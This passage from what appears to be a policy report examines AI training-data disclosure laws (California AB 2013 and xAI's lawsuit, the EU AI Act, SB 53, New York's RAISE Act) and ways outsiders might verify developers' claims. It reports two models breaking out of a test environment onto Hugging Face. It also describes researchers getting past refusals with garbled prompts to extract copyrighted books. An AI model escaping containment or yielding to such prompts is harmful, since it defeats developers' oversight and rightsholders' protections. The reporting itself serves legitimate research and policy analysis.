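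The EPA examined about 39,000 FracFocus forms from January 2011 to February 2013. Companies had withheld 11 per cent of the ingredients, and at least one was withheld on more than 70 per cent of the forms. The second figure is much higher because each form lists many ingredients. If a form lists ten and each has an 11 per cent chance of being withheld, the chance that at least one is withheld is 69 per cent. The higher figure matters more to a neighbour who wants to test her well water, because she needs the complete list.

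*Hydraulic Fracturing Chemicals Reporting* (Konschnik and Dayalu, 2016) covered about 96,000 forms filed up to April 2015 and found that the share of withheld ingredients had risen to 16.5 per cent. It also found that companies withheld about a quarter as much when they listed all the chemicals in the well together, without saying which product each came from.

Suppose a friction reducer contains chemicals A, B and C, and a biocide contains D and E. A form that lists chemicals by product gives a rival the ingredients of both. A single list of A to E still shows neighbours exactly what went into the ground, but the rival has to work out which chemicals make up the friction reducer. The supplier needed to protect the combination, and most of the names were secret only because the form tied them to a product. Companies chose which format to use, so some of the difference may come from less secretive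 companies choosing the combined list. But the gap is large, and the format is a plausible explanation.

Withholding was still common. Underhill and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes of the Halliburton Loophole*, counted 7.2 billion pounds of proprietary chemicals in reports from 2014 to 2021, more than 25 times the total reported weight of chemicals regulated under federal drinking water law.

Some of the secrets were probably worth keeping. *Learning by Viewing?* (Fetter, Steck and colleagues, 2018) found that shale gas companies' chemical mixtures grew more alike after disclosure became compulsory, in a pattern that suggests imitation. Companies that copied successfully got more productive wells, but experimentation declined. When a company declares its own exemption, the form does not show whether the company is protecting a valuable recipe or hiding an embarrassing ingredient.

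Lawmakers have made the same compromise for AI. SB 53, California's law on the safety of the most advanced models, lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls this a safety valve that makes takings claims less likely, though it may undercut transparency. AB 2013, the training data law, has no such provision.

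### xAI against California

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data used to develop their generative models. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. It claimed that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, compelled it to speak, and was too vague to follow. The next day it published a short summary that it said revealed no secrets. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, saying the law "hands competitors a roadmap" for training models, as quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

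On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training data law. He accepted that xAI could sue, because it had published only a limited summary and plainly did not want to say more, and the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it. The fullest account is *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), from PPC Land, a trade news site for the marketing industry.

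The takings claim failed at this stage because xAI had not said what its secrets were. In its complaint, xAI argued that datasets can differ in ways that matter to competitors, but admitted that many AI companies use overlapping ones. It did not claim that its own were unique, unusually large, or cleaned in a distinctive way. The judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret in principle, but said that xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" did not show that its own datasets were, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). In the Monsanto and tobacco cases, it was clear which research and which ingredient lists were at issue. xAI may be able to fix this by describing its datasets to the court under seal.

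The free speech claim came closer to succeeding. Judge Bernal regarded AB 2013 as a law that makes companies address the public directly rather than report to the government. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, normally applies strict scrutiny to such laws unless the speech is commercial. He thought the speech probably was commercial, because it helps people choose between AI products, so he applied the Central Hudson test, which is harder on the state than Zauderer. He said xAI's argument that no consumer could judge a model from information about its training data strained credulity. But he did not yet have enough evidence to decide whether the law requires more disclosure than necessary. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), he concluded that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was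 likely to win, which a preliminary injunction requires.

He found the vagueness claim less persuasive. xAI said it could not tell what "dataset" meant, yet it had used the word throughout its own complaint.

xAI appealed. Its opening brief in May called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported, and asked for strict scrutiny. California answered in July that facts which help consumers compare models are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that the institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, filed on the state's side. It argues that laws promoting accurate information about commercial products deserve relaxed review, and that this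 one puts no undue burden on xAI's speech.

Three judges of the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. One of them, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end, much the same worry that decided the Vermont milk case. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to the newsletter *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

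The earlier cases point in different directions. Most of what AB 2013 requires, such as the sources of the data and the dates of collection, is closer to a "Born in Canada" label than to a confession of guilt. But developers must also say whether the data include copyrighted material, which a developer facing copyright lawsuits may find less neutral. xAI also tried to show that the law is about bias in AI, a politically disputed subject. It relied on a 2018 case in which the Supreme Court refused to apply Zauderer to notices that California required in pregnancy centres opposed to abortion, partly because abortion is controversial. Judge Bernal rejected the comparison on the facts, since the language about bias came from a union federation that supported the bill, not from the statute. The D.C. Circuit's view that Zauderer covers only advertising and labels would hurt California, because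 developers publish their summaries on a website, but it does not bind judges in the Ninth Circuit.

Timing may help xAI's takings claim. The law covers models released since January 2022, although the governor signed it only in September 2024. Sokhansanj thinks this retroactive reach could strengthen the claim, because a company that built its datasets before the signing had no warning that it would have to describe them. xAI launched in 2023, so it can make this argument about its first year or so of work. But OpenAI and Anthropic have published summaries without suing, and OpenAI's is particularly general. If the attorney general accepts such summaries, xAI will struggle to show that complying would reveal a secret. The state would then win more easily, partly because the law required so little. xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect.

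The Ninth Circuit is deciding only whether California may enforce AB 2013 against xAI while the case continues, so its ruling may not settle whether the law is valid. The refusal in March did not settle that either. Judge Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the Ninth Circuit rules, and xAI must meanwhile comply like any other developer. In April 2026 xAI also sued to block Colorado's AI law on constitutional grounds (Simpson, 2026, *xAI v. Bonta*).

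## What must AI developers disclose about training and deployment?

xAI must go on publishing a summary of its training data while its lawsuit against California continues, but it can largely decide for itself how much to put in it. AB 2013 requires only a "high-level summary" and does not define the term. The European Union has a similar law with a fixed form to fill in. Three other sets of rules cover the deployment process, which is how a developer releases, uses, monitors and safeguards a model after training, including inside the company.

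| Rule | What developers disclose | Recipient | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Training data summary | Public | None named | None stated |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Training data summary; technical file | Public; AI Office | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework and model reports; incidents and internal risks | Public; state emergency office | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
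| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Public; state financial regulator | Attorney general; new state office for some duties | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Risk assessments and incidents | AI Office | AI Office | Same as Article 53 |

### California's twelve items

AB 2013 applies to generative AI that Californians can use, free or paid, if the developer has released or substantially modified it since January 2022. The developer must post its summary on its website, according to the statute's text on FindLaw.

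The first two of the twelve items are the sources or owners of the datasets and how the data serve the system's purpose. The developer must also give the number of data points, which can be in ranges, and describe their types. It must state whether the data include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, whether it bought or licensed the data, and whether they contain personal information or aggregate consumer information. The last four items are any cleaning or processing, the period of collection, the dates when the developer first used the data, and whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that an AI model generated.

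An earlier version of the bill required a description of each dataset. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, legislators replaced this with a high-level summary partly because a developer's choice of datasets might be proprietary. The firm says one description of all the datasets arguably falls short of the law's purpose and text, though some developers may claim it is enough.

California's law on AI training data has narrow exemptions. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists systems for security, for operating aircraft and for national defence. Because the law has no size threshold, the law firm Goodwin (2026) warns that even a small company may be covered if it materially modifies someone else's model.

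Some small firms have therefore published summaries, and these can be more exact than those of the large laboratories. Gemini Legal, which retrieves medical records, trained a tool to pick out patients' appointments. It reports using about 20,000 documents with about 38 million pages of text, an average of 1,900 pages each, so either the documents are very long or a figure is wrong. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists general kinds of source, such as public data and data from partners, and gives the size as "trillions of tokens" (words or parts of words). Gemini Legal's only source was its own files, so exact figures revealed little.

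The statute names no enforcer and sets no penalty, as the law firm Davis+Gilbert points out. A legislative committee expected officials to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, according to Perkins Coie. Under that law, the attorney general and some local prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation, but private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property. A novelist who only wants to know whether a model was trained on her books would probably have no claim.

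### Europe's public summary and private file

Article 53 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and are built into other firms' products. A developer that puts one on the EU market must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. It must also give firms that build on the model the information they need, and keep a technical file for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

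The technical file is much more detailed than the summary. It covers the model's design and training method, where the data came from, how the developer obtained and selected them, and how much computing power and energy the training took. The AI Office gets the file only if it asks, and must protect trade secrets. The EU therefore avoids much of the conflict in the tobacco case, because the public gets only an outline and the details are available only to the regulator. Developers that release a model openly can usually skip the technical file, but they must still publish the summary.

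The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the form of the summary. The developer gives a range for the size of its training data, names the large public datasets it used, and declares whether it licensed data, crawled the web, used customers' conversations or trained on synthetic data. If it crawled the web, it must list the top 10 per cent of domain names by amount of content, though small firms may list fewer. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should help rightsholders judge whether developers respected the conditions for text and data mining. EU copyright law generally lets companies mine published text unless the owner has opted out.

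The size ranges are wide. For text, they are less than a billion tokens, a billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. A developer that trained on 11 trillion tokens ticks the same box as one that trained on 500 trillion.

The duty began in August 2025 for new models, while models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. The Commission could not fine anyone until 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package that amended the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change Article 53's timetable, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*.

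### What enforcement has produced

Several of the biggest developers ignored the duty while it carried no penalty. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a Tech Policy Press article, reported in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no EU summary.

AIAL, an AI accountability research group at Trinity College Dublin, has been finding and grading the summaries. It had found 39 by 7 August (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026) and 80 by early December (*GPAI Training Transparency*, its running list). The list includes OpenAI, Google and xAI. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary in August, but ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent have since published theirs. Some of the increase comes from new models, but the timing suggests that the prospect of fines also contributed.

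AIAL also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary and lack one. This number is less certain, because a developer may need to publish only one summary for a model and its variants. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and if it built Sol from Luna, it may not need a separate one. AIAL could also have missed some summaries, since developers often put them where few people would look. It found OpenAI's on a general help page about the AI Act.

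The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in these dealings, adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the riskiest models got extra questions. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores such a request or answers it misleadingly. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which it needs because, as WilmerHale notes, it will not audit the training content itself. AIAL, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the AI Office is also investigating developers' summaries of their training content. No fines are publicly known so far.

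The office has few people for the work. Its unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### Three answers to the same form

Developers fill in the form very differently. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, describe commercial models. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes Apertus 1.5, which the institute trained on public data.

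| Question | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl; others on GitHub and Hugging Face, unnamed | 18 named, with licences |
| Websites crawled | Kinds of site | Kinds of site | No details |
| Licensed data | "Other" | Yes, no names | None |
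| Users' conversations | Yes, from ChatGPT and Codex | Yes, with users' permission | None |
| Source of synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed models | Kinds of model | No details |

A French food blogger might want to know whether these models learned from her site. OpenAI says it crawled "community and general-interest sites", among other kinds. Anthropic mentions technical documentation, reference sites and "top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net", which cover much of the web. Both used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that she could search, but the archive comes in dated versions and neither company gives the dates of the versions it used. AIAL reported in August that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them.

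The Swiss summary is much more useful to her. She can download FineWeb-2, one of the web text collections it names, and search it for her address. She would still have to find out whether the institute later filtered out her pages, and the institute has so far published the filtering code only for the previous version of the text data.

Even the Swiss institute left out some information. It reports that it used a web crawler but not which one, so the blogger cannot tell what to block. It also says it used synthetic data but gives no details, while OpenAI names three of the models that generated the synthetic data it used.

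Some of the commercial answers need careful reading. OpenAI ticks "no" when asked whether it trained GPT-6 Astra on users' interactions with that model, but "yes" for interactions with its other products, including ChatGPT, so the first answer alone would be misleading. On licensing, it ticks "Other" and explains that its partnerships may include access to unpublished archives. Anthropic says some of its data comes from "acquired physical texts", presumably printed books, but doesn't name them or say how many. It also discloses that it may train on its employees' use of internal models, which few outsiders would have thought to ask about.

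AIAL grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. Apertus 1.5 gets B+ for transparency and A+ for usefulness, GPT-6 Astra gets C+ and D+, and Claude Opus 5 gets C and D+. Of the 64 summaries graded by early December, only 11 earned a B or better for usefulness, and Adobe is the only large company that published one of them. AIAL wants fuller disclosure, and its grades reflect that. The developers that do well mostly train on open data, so they have fewer secrets to protect and fewer copyright lawsuits to fear.

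More complete disclosures would not necessarily be useful. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) compare data transparency rules to nutrition labels and argue that policymakers have given too little attention to research on which disclosures work.

### After training

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The law covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

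Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes duties the law places on large AI developers. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a report on it that includes the risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

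The fourth duty concerns new models that developers use internally, for example to write code, before releasing them. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a large developer must send the emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential. The public will get only an annual report on incidents, anonymised and aggregated, starting in 2027.

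SB 53 has stronger enforcement than AB 2013. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and a large developer that breaks its own published framework commits a violation. That gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, but it also lets a court enforce them. The law bars retaliation against employees who assess safety risks and report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Investigators caught the honey importers largely through insiders, and insiders may matter even more when a model runs on a company's own servers.

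New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the act requires the same frameworks and model reports as California's SB 53 and defines catastrophic risk in the same way. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, while California normally allows 15 days. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. The office can write detailed rules, so the two states' requirements may come to differ.

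In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. They can show compliance by signing the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, or find another way to satisfy the AI Office. Signatories send the office a safety framework and a report on each model around the time of its release, and report incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They have to publish summaries of the framework and reports only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk, so Europeans may learn less under the Code than Californians do under SB 53.

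In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news service Yicai. The duty to report serious incidents already applied, but the Commission could not yet fine companies for breaking it.

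No federal measure appears to have displaced the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Eleven months later the Ninth Circuit was still hearing argument about AB 2013. Congress could override all three laws.

### How much developers were disclosing already

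The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023, measures what developers make public. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself and 36 its use. One indicator is whether the company discloses its five largest sources of licensed data. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six.

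Companies scored an average of about 41 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Meta scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one.

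The fall since 2024 is partly due to changes in method. The researchers made several indicators harder and added four companies, including the two lowest scorers. But six companies from the previous edition lost between 2 and 37 points, and some stopped disclosing information they had given before. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

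Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use the models and what effects this has. They were more willing to publish tests of a model's abilities and risks, though seldom in enough detail for anyone to repeat them. The model reports that SB 53 requires therefore mostly cover information companies were already inclined to publish, while the training data laws require information they were much more reluctant to share.

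The index came out in December 2025, just before AB 2013 took effect, so it cannot show what the laws changed. AIAL's list gives some indication of their effect. xAI and Midjourney, at the bottom of the index, have both published EU summaries, but AIAL could find none for four of IBM's recent models.

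## Can outsiders check what an AI developer says about its process?

AIAL can grade a training data summary for how much it discloses, but cannot check whether the summary is true. Similarly, if a developer told the French food blogger that it had never used her site, she could check that only against the finished model.

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next word in each text. The model doesn't keep the texts as files, so nobody can open it and find a list of what went into it. As with refined oil, processing removes most evidence of origin but sometimes leaves a trace.

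### Testing for one text

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular text. A model usually predicts a text it was trained on a little better than one it wasn't. But some texts, such as a standard pancake recipe, are easy to predict even without training on them, so a good test needs a comparison. The tester trains many similar models, some on data that includes the recipe and some on data that doesn't, and checks which group the model in question resembles.

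Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran one of the strongest tests for whether a text was in a model's training data, at a scale nobody had tried before. They trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion weights each. They measured success by AUC, which is how often the test scores a text from the training data higher than one from outside it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect test gets 1. Under normal training conditions, the best result was 0.699, and the result for the largest model was 0.553.

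The test worked better on models that had trained on the same data several times. For one model, the score rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. But developers commonly train on their data only once, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the signal from any single text gets weaker as models and datasets grow.

Later results are no better. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) is a benchmark built on OLMo 2, a model with publicly documented training data, so researchers know which texts were used. It covers both the first and later stages of training, and pairs texts that were used with similar ones that weren't. The best test for telling them apart scored 0.68. Curated mathematical data was much easier to detect than anything else.

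Suppose a recipe site has 10,000 pages and a developer trained on 1,000 of them. The site's owner uses a test that flags 15 per cent of the pages the developer used and 5 per cent of those it didn't, which is about what an AUC of 0.67 implies. The test correctly flags 150 pages and wrongly flags 450, so three out of four flagged pages were not used. Flagging only the highest-scoring texts helps, but only up to a point. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' test rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 287 were not in it.

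For many texts the verdict was nearly arbitrary, because training the same model on the same data in a different order could reverse it.

### Why a flag is not proof

Instead of judging single pages, the owner could use the total number flagged. If the developer had used none of the site, the test should have flagged about 500 pages by chance. It flagged 600, which is far too many to be luck. Combining weak evidence in this way makes a test more powerful.

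However, some researchers argue that even this cannot prove that a developer used the data, because the calculation assumes that the rate of false flags is 5 per cent. If the true rate on this site is 6 per cent, the test would also produce 600 flags for a developer that used none of it. To measure the rate, the owner needs pages just like her own that the developer certainly did not use. She could use pages she wrote after the model's training ended, but those mention newer dishes and gadgets, so the test may be detecting their age. Hayes and colleagues note that earlier studies separated texts by date and reported scores of about 0.8, while in controlled comparisons such tests often barely beat guessing. A clean measurement would require training the same model again without her pages, which only the developer can do.

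It is also unclear what counts as using a text. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) describes exact membership in the training data as a blurred target because the web is so repetitive. A page the developer never collected may share most of its wording with one it did. A collected page may also have been paraphrased before training, in which case the original is technically not in the data.

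A negative result gives the owner even less information. In the example, the test missed 850 of the 1,000 pages the developer had used. Hayes and colleagues found that texts used early in training tend to be harder to detect than texts used near the end, so a developer that used her site in the first week of training has a good chance of passing the test.

### Getting the text back out

Getting the model to reproduce the text is much more convincing. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried this on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a novel, told it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. The other two refused, so the researchers sent garbled versions of the instruction until one worked. The table shows their best results for *Harry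 Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Garbled attempts needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

A model can't produce nearly all of a novel by luck, but such results are the best cases. The researchers mostly chose books that another model was already known to have memorised, and most of their experiments on eleven books in copyright recovered a tenth of the text or less. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (the 2025 study of 14 models and 200 books) found that memorisation varies a lot between models and between books, so a model may have memorised parts of one plaintiff's work and nothing of another's.

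Failing to extract a text from a model is also weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. Hayes's group tried to extract the texts that their membership test had correctly identified as training data. They calculated that even the most promising one would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success.

When a model reproduces a short passage, that doesn't prove it trained on the text. Shen and colleagues, who compare data transparency rules to nutrition labels in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, cite experiments in which models completed passages word for word without having trained on them, by stitching together fragments from other texts. Even if a model reproduces a whole novel, that shows only that the developer had the text, not whether it bought a copy, licensed it or took it from a pirate library.

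Whether text can be extracted from a model still matters in court. Ahmed and colleagues note that in the first two American cases decided on training, both judges remarked that the writers who sued had brought no compelling evidence of models reproducing their books. A German court ruled against OpenAI in a case where simple prompts were enough to extract memorised text, and held that the memorised text inside the model could itself be an infringing copy. That ruling is under appeal.

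### Planting a mark

The blogger can get around the problem of false flags if she prepares before the developer collects her site. She generates 1,000 random strings of letters, picks one at random, and puts it at the bottom of every post. Researchers call such a string a canary. Later she measures how well the model predicts each of the 1,000 strings. If the model has never trained on her site, the canary has exactly a one in 1,000 chance of being the best predicted. She knows this because she picked it at random, so she doesn't have to guess how often the test would wrongly flag pages like hers.

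A data watermark works on the same principle but is harder to spot because it spreads a faint statistical pattern through the wording. Developers can also watermark their models' output to find out whether a competitor has trained on it.

Canaries and watermarks can't help with anything already published and collected. A developer that cleans its data may remove the strings, deliberately or not, and a string on a small site may leave no trace. The blogger also needs to see the probability the model assigns to each string, which commercial services often don't provide. Shen and colleagues think these methods could give indisputable evidence of use, but list making the marks survive as an open problem.

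### Retracing a training run

A developer's own records allow much stronger checks than the model alone does. During training, developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. A full training transcript contains these checkpoints, the settings, and the data in the order the developer used it. A checker can take one checkpoint, train it on the next stretch of listed data, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint, which it shouldn't if the developer used other data.

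In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a scheme meant mainly to let a developer show that it had done the work of training a model. Other researchers then found ways to forge the proofs. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) adapted the idea to verify training data and combined several checks into one protocol, which catches all the attacks published by then. The checker retrains the stretches of training in which the weights moved suspiciously, plus some chosen at random. Retraining the random ones shows how far the weights normally move, which matters if the developer slipped undeclared data into every stretch. Retraining never reproduces the weights exactly, so the checker accepts any result within a set tolerance.

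Retraining randomly chosen stretches of a run catches widespread falsification much more reliably than isolated falsification. Suppose a run has 10,000 stretches and the developer falsified 100 of them. A checker who retrains 300 at random will hit at least one of the false ones about 95 per cent of the time. This means repeating 3 per cent of the original training, which is expensive for the largest models. If the developer falsified only one stretch, to hide a single pirated collection, a sample of the same size will include it 3 per cent of the time. Looking for unusual changes in the weights should improve those odds, but by how much depends on how strongly the hidden data affected the weights.

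Developers would not want to hand over a transcript, since it contains nearly everything they regard as secret. They can commit to it without revealing it by publishing a hash, a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes completely. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes how to combine the hashes of all the records into one signed code, so that a checker can later verify part of a run without seeing the rest. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the developer first supplies only hashes. It then loads the real records into a computer cluster that both sides trust, runs the checks there and reports the result, so the checker never sees the data.

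Cryptographers are working on proofs that every training step used only the committed data, which anyone could verify without seeing the data. Another approach trains the model inside a sealed part of a chip that certifies which code it ran. Shen and colleagues treat both as research directions, not as tools that a regulator could require now. They also mention that a small edit to a text changes its hash. If the developer had changed one comma in the blogger's post, a list of hashes would not show her that it had used the edited copy.

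Even an honest and complete transcript of a model's training leaves out the original sources behind any synthetic data. Such a transcript for GPT-6 Astra would list the text that GPT-5.6 generated for it, but not the websites that GPT-5.6 had learned from. The checker would also need the transcript for GPT-5.6, and for whichever models supplied its data.

### Counting the chips

A developer could also submit a genuine transcript for one training run and not disclose another, but computing records could expose the omission. If a chip does 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would take nearly four months to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in California's safety law. If the developer rented the chips from a cloud provider, the provider would have billing records. Relatively few providers could fill such an order, so outsiders might be able to find undisclosed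 runs by checking with them.

A regulator could also use the records to check how much data a developer says it used. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. A model with a trillion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the cloud provider had billed for five times that, the regulator could ask what the rest was for.

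A cloud bill that shows more computing than a developer declared may have an innocent explanation, because developers run many experiments and abandon many versions for every model they release. The bill also can't show whether the training data was licensed, which is what most rightsholders want to know, because training on a pirated book takes as much computing as training on a licensed one. Some of the largest developers, including Google, train in their own data centres, so they keep their own records. Cloud records therefore look most useful for finding large undeclared training runs.

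### Seeing the data itself

Shen and colleagues sort disclosure into five levels, according to what the developer hands over.

| Level | What the developer provides | What a checker can verify |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Size, kinds of source, cleaning, whether there is personal or copyrighted material | Very little from the model alone |
| 1b. Supply chain | Who collected, licensed and labelled the data, and on what terms | Very little, unless a supplier or worker complains |
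| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no for any text a person submits | Whether a given text was used, if the answers are honest |
| 2b. Subset access | Part of the data, or a sample | What the data are like, if the sample is large and random |
| 2c. Full access | All the data for one or more stages of training | Almost anything, except whether some data were left out |

An outside checker may be able to confirm that the data a developer shows her was used to train the model, by comparing how well the model predicts that data with how well it predicts other text. Confirming that no other data was used is much harder, because she would have to know what to test for.

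The table also shows what Shen's group calls the specification gap, a mismatch between a rule's purpose and what it makes firms disclose. Supporters of California's training data law hoped it would help protect copyright and privacy, but the law requires only levels 1a and 1b. The blogger would need membership access to find out whether her own posts were used, and no current policy requires that. Someone who wanted to know whether a medical model's data represented patients like her would need at least level 2b. Even then, a representative dataset wouldn't guarantee a fair model, and developers can correct for a skewed one during training.

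Courts can order access that the statutes don't require. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case that began in 2023, a federal district court allowed the plaintiffs to inspect OpenAI's training data. This is the closest outsiders have come to level 2c at a large commercial developer, but it requires a lawsuit that reaches discovery.

Inspectors also have to know how to search. Shen and colleagues warn that the obvious method, looking for exact strings of words from the plaintiff's book, misses copies with typing errors, paraphrases and translations. A developer that wanted to hide its use of a book could have another model reword it first. A search for the novelist's sentences would then find nothing, and the developer could truthfully say so.

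### Who would do the checking

The enforcement gap is the difference between what the law requires and what is enforced. Shen and colleagues illustrate it with the nutrition label. In 1994 the FDA tested a random sample of foods and found that 48 per cent misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and USDA later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Those agencies employ many scientists, and a laboratory can measure vitamin C. A claim about trillions of words of training data is much harder to test, and few government agencies have many AI experts.

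Developers also have a reason to prefer a penalty over full disclosure. California might collect $2,500 per violation for a poor summary of training data, but an honest statement about copyrighted data could help a plaintiff win a copyright case worth far more.

The third problem, the impact gap, is that even an accurate disclosure may change nothing. Most people would not read a full account of a training dataset, and those who did might have no alternative if every capable model was trained on much the same web pages. Firms can also comply in ways that make the disclosure useless. After the United States required food labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because a company risks less by declaring sesame than by missing some. In its summary for California, Google similarly states that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright",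 a claim no checker could show to be false.

### Checking what happens after training

Training data leaves traces in a model that outsiders can test for, but deployment practices don't. For example, nobody can tell from using Claude whether Anthropic monitors what its staff and AI agents do with unreleased versions, so an outside checker has to rely on what the company shows.

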